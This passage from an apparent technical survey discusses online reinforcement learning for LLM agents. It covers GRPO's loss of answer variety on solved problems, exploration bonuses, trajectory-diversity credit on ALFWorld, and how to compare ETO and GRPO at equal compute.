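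Huang and Zhu tested where the guidance should stop. On WebShop, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 80.8% of tasks when the general advice stopped at the mistake, 77.6% when it continued to the end, and 72.8% when ETRO divided the attempt at a random step. The location of the mistake evidently matters in online training too, which fits the finding that step-level pairs work better than whole-trajectory pairs.

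#### Variety lost on the problems already solved

Collecting new attempts during training doesn't ensure that they will be varied. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tracked two models through GRPO training on fixed sets of mathematics problems. They counted how many problems each model had solved at least once, and how many it solved when they drew the same number of answers from it as it was before GRPO training. The model in training solved new problems faster at first but eventually had solved fewer in total.

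This is surprising because GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem the model has never solved. If each problem affected only itself, training would leave the model's answers to unsolved problems unchanged. But all the problems share the same weights, so as training concentrated the model on its correct answers to solved problems, its answers to unsolved ones also became less varied. This made it less likely to find a solution, and when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gets no signal and the problem stays unsolved.

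Performance can also decline during online training on fixed problems. Llama-3.1-8B did worse overall on the mathematics test problems after 700 training steps than after 100. The CoEvolve agents' performance showed a similar rise and fall on a fixed set of app tasks.

Song, Kempe and Munos tried rewarding answers that the model had rarely given. An answer that has appeared *N* times earns a bonus of $\sqrt{1/N}$. This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve its test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. The adjusted version beat plain GRPO on nearly all their test measures.

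Agents need a different measure of diversity, because two successful attempts can reach the same end state by very different routes. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the developer choose what should vary, such as the places the agent visits or the types of action it takes. Their method gives each attempt a bonus based on its average distance from the others in its group. The bonus has to differ between attempts, because one shared by the whole group would cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean.

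GiGPO is a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with credit for visiting different places added to GiGPO.

| Weight on variety | Chores completed (%) | Variety of places visited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1 | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 90.0 | 0.136 |

The agent's success rate under ordinary conditions hardly changed, while its successful routes became up to 58% more varied. Other versions of the credit lowered the success rate to as low as 86.8%. On chores with known alternative solutions, the more varied agent's success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher when users restricted which locations it could use, and 7.5 points higher when something in the environment was disrupted.

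The variety credit is also relevant to the shortage. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the ordinary advantages are zero, but the credit still pushes the agent towards unusual attempts. This could help it find a first success at a task it always fails, or could equally lead it to unusual ways of failing. Fu, Cao and colleagues don't separate these effects or test whether variety delays a decline.

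### Comparing the two at equal cost

The high scores of online agents don't show that online training is the better use of a fixed budget, because neither Huang and Zhu nor Fu, Cao and colleagues include repeated DPO in their comparisons. The methods also use very different amounts of data, with ETO's two rounds on WebShop needing 3,876 attempts and a single GRPO pass over the same tasks, with groups of eight, needing 15,504.

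In the closest comparison, by Chen and Yuille, Agentic-DPO roughly matched GRPO and took much less time per training step. But Agentic-DPO relies heavily on imitation, and shorter steps don't necessarily mean less total training time.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. *Iterative Policy Optimization*, whose agents improved over several rounds without collapsing, keeps ETO's separate stages of collecting and training but updates the agent with GRPO. In each round, the agent holds 400 conversations, four for each of 100 scenarios. Before updating the agent, the method uses the results to fit a new value model, which predicts how well a conversation will turn out after a given reply. It sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, because training was stable without it.

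A fair test would start ETO, GRPO and a combined method from the same cloned agent and give each the same number of processor hours. ETO would also need to use the processor hours it saves for more attempts per task, since making only one attempt per round is one reason it runs out of pairs.
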